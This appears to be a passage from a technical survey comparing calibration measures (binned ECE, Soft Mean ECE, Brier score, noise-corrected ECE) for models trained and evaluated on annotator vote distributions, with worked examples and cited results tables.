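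The noise still matters to anyone who wants to know how far a model is from the posterior. Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, call the uncorrected average "severely biased" as an estimate of that distance. They tested it with a perfect predictor and true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. For one class, the uncorrected average would be 0.083 with two votes per item and 0.033 with five, however many items there were. They correct it by subtracting

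s_i(1 − s_i)/(m − 1)

from each term, which makes the average unbiased. The correction requires at least two votes per item, and single terms can be negative. With five votes, a share of 0.8 and a prediction of 0.7, the squared distance is 0.01 and the correction is 0.04. Only the average over many items is meaningful.

They also explain why the Brier score catches a constant that binned scores miss. Let c be the average posterior among all inputs that receive the same prediction f. Then

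E(f − η)² = E(f − c)² + E(c − η)².

The first term is calibration error, which recalibration can remove. The second is grouping loss, which measures how much the posterior varies among inputs that get the same prediction. Binned scores estimate only calibration error. Model B has zero grouping loss because it gives different predictions to inputs with different posteriors. A constant prediction of 0.5 has zero calibration error but a grouping loss of 0.167.

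Leznik accepts that the Brier score works with soft labels, but prefers Soft Mean ECE on the grounds that it shows the error in each bin. Soft Mean ECE is a single number, though, so it doesn't show the separate bins either. A reliability diagram does show them, and one can draw it with soft labels and report it next to a Brier score.

Brier scores on soft labels and on binary labels are not comparable. In *Atomic Calibration*, one method of measuring Llama 3 8B's confidence about biographies has a Brier score of 0.178 on single claims but only 0.033 on whole answers. An answer's confidence and score are averages over its claims, and the square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares. If every answer had the same number of claims, the whole-answer Brier score could therefore never be higher than the single-claim score, for any model. *Atomic Calibration* nevertheless takes such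 gaps as evidence that models are worse calibrated on claims.

### Different measures on the same models

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) shows how much the choice matters with real votes. Kohli trained a language model on ChaosNLI in several ways and tested it on 467 held-out sentence pairs with 100 votes each. One version learned from majority labels and another from vote shares. A third used label smoothing, which assigned about 80% to the majority class and 10% to each of the other two. All figures are averages over five training runs.

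| Measure | Majority labels | Smoothed majority labels | Vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-label ECE on majority labels | 0.036 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| Soft Mean ECE, averaged over classes | 0.090 | 0.050 | 0.031 |
| Brier score on vote shares | 0.118 | 0.095 | 0.079 |
| Correlation of model and vote entropy | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

Kohli calls the second measure distributional ECE. On the usual ECE, the model trained on vote shares looks almost three times as badly calibrated as the one trained on majority labels, but it ranks first on all three measures that use the votes. It also had the highest entropy correlation when Kohli trained it on 80 annotators' votes and tested it on the votes of the other 20.

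The smoothed model again shows the weakness of binned scores, because smoothing nearly halved its binned error without making it better at identifying which items annotators disagree about. Kohli split the Brier score into components and found that smoothing reduced the calibration part from 0.033 to 0.012 but left resolution, which measures how much the vote shares differ between bins, at about 0.16. Kohli writes that a model with the same uncertainty for every item has a resolution near zero, which doesn't fit the 0.16 figure. Resolution also rewards a model for picking the right class, and the smoothed model does that well.

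Kohli found that the entropy of three votes correlates with the entropy of all 100 at only 0.44, rising to 0.74 for ten votes and 0.85 for twenty. So on a test set with three votes per item, even if a model reported the 100-vote shares, the entropy of its predictions would correlate with the entropy of the votes at only about 0.44. Kohli's main result is that about ten annotators per item are enough to train a model to match the vote distribution, while matching the entropy takes 20 to 50. Those numbers apply only to training, because every test item had 100 votes.

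### Correcting for annotators' errors

Hanada and Futami, who treat votes as error-prone reports of a true label, correct for the errors. Their noise-corrected ECE replaces each vote v with

u = (v − a) / (b − a),

where a and b are the annotator's probabilities of voting 1 when the true label is 0 and 1 respectively. It then averages the corrected votes in each bin and compares them with the mean prediction as usual.

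With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, a vote of 1 becomes 1.125 and a vote of 0 becomes −0.125. In the earlier example with such annotators, 66% of the votes were positive, so the average corrected vote is 0.66 × 1.125 − 0.34 × 0.125 = 0.70, which is the true share of positives.

The error rates a and b are usually unknown, and they can't be determined from one annotator's votes. If 66% of the votes are positive, they could come from a perfect annotator when 66% of the items are truly positive, or from the annotator above when 70% are. With three or more annotators whose errors are independent, the pattern of agreement determines the rates, provided at least one annotator is known to be right more often than chance. Two are enough if the model's scores can be used to divide the items into groups with different shares of truly positive items.

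The method worked well on the CIFAR-10 animal-or-vehicle task, although nobody could check its assumptions there. The table compares the noise-corrected score, which used only the votes, with the error against the original labels.

| Predictions | Error against original labels | Noise-corrected ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Recalibrated on raw votes | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| Recalibrated on corrected votes | 0.5% | 0.5% |

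Correcting the votes is less reliable when annotators are barely better than chance. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, the corrected votes are 3 and −2, so the bin averages are very noisy.

This correction can't fix thresholded labels. It assumes that, for a given true label, an annotator's error rate does not depend on the model's prediction. Suppose the sampled label is treated as the true label, and the thresholded label, with a cut-off of 0.5, as an annotator's vote. Among inputs whose sampled label is 0, the thresholded label is always right if the posterior is 0.4 and always wrong if it is 0.6. When the model reports the exact posterior, the error rate therefore jumps from 0 to 100% as the prediction crosses the cut-off.

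Applying the correction anyway makes the result worse. In the running example, the overall rates are a = 0.115 and b = 0.885, so the labels 0 and 1 become −0.15 and 1.15. These are further from the predictions, which raises the exact posterior's limiting error from 0.115 to 0.265. Estimating the rates from several annotators would not help if they all applied the same cut-off to the same posterior. They would always agree, so their estimated error rates would be zero and the score would stay at 0.115.

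### Three models on the running example

The table gives the value each measure approaches on a large test set. The binned scores use ten bins, and the thresholded labels use a cut-off of 0.5. The soft labels are the exact posteriors.

| Measure | Exact posterior | Overconfident model B | Constant 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binned ECE, thresholded labels | 0.115 | 0.039 | 0 |
| Soft Mean ECE, or binned ECE on sampled labels | 0 | 0.077 | 0 |
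| Mean distance to soft labels | 0 | 0.077 | 0.385 |
| Brier score, soft labels | 0 | 0.012 | 0.167 |
| Brier score, sampled labels | 0.083 | 0.095 | 0.250 |

On thresholded labels, binned ECE ranks the exact posterior last, below even the constant. Soft Mean ECE ranks it above model B but ties it with the constant. Only the measures in the last three rows rank it first without a tie.

Ferrer and Ramos would use a score like those in the last two rows to choose between models, and would use calibration measures only to decide whether a model needs recalibrating. The example supports this division, because recalibration could remove all of model B's excess Brier score of 0.012 but none of the constant's 0.167.

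The last row can be computed without soft labels. Each of its values is 0.083 higher than the one above it because sampled labels add the same noise to every model's score, so the differences between models are unchanged. These differences are large enough to detect in a small test set. The exact posterior would have a lower Brier score than model B more than 99% of the time with 500 sampled labels, but never with thresholded labels.
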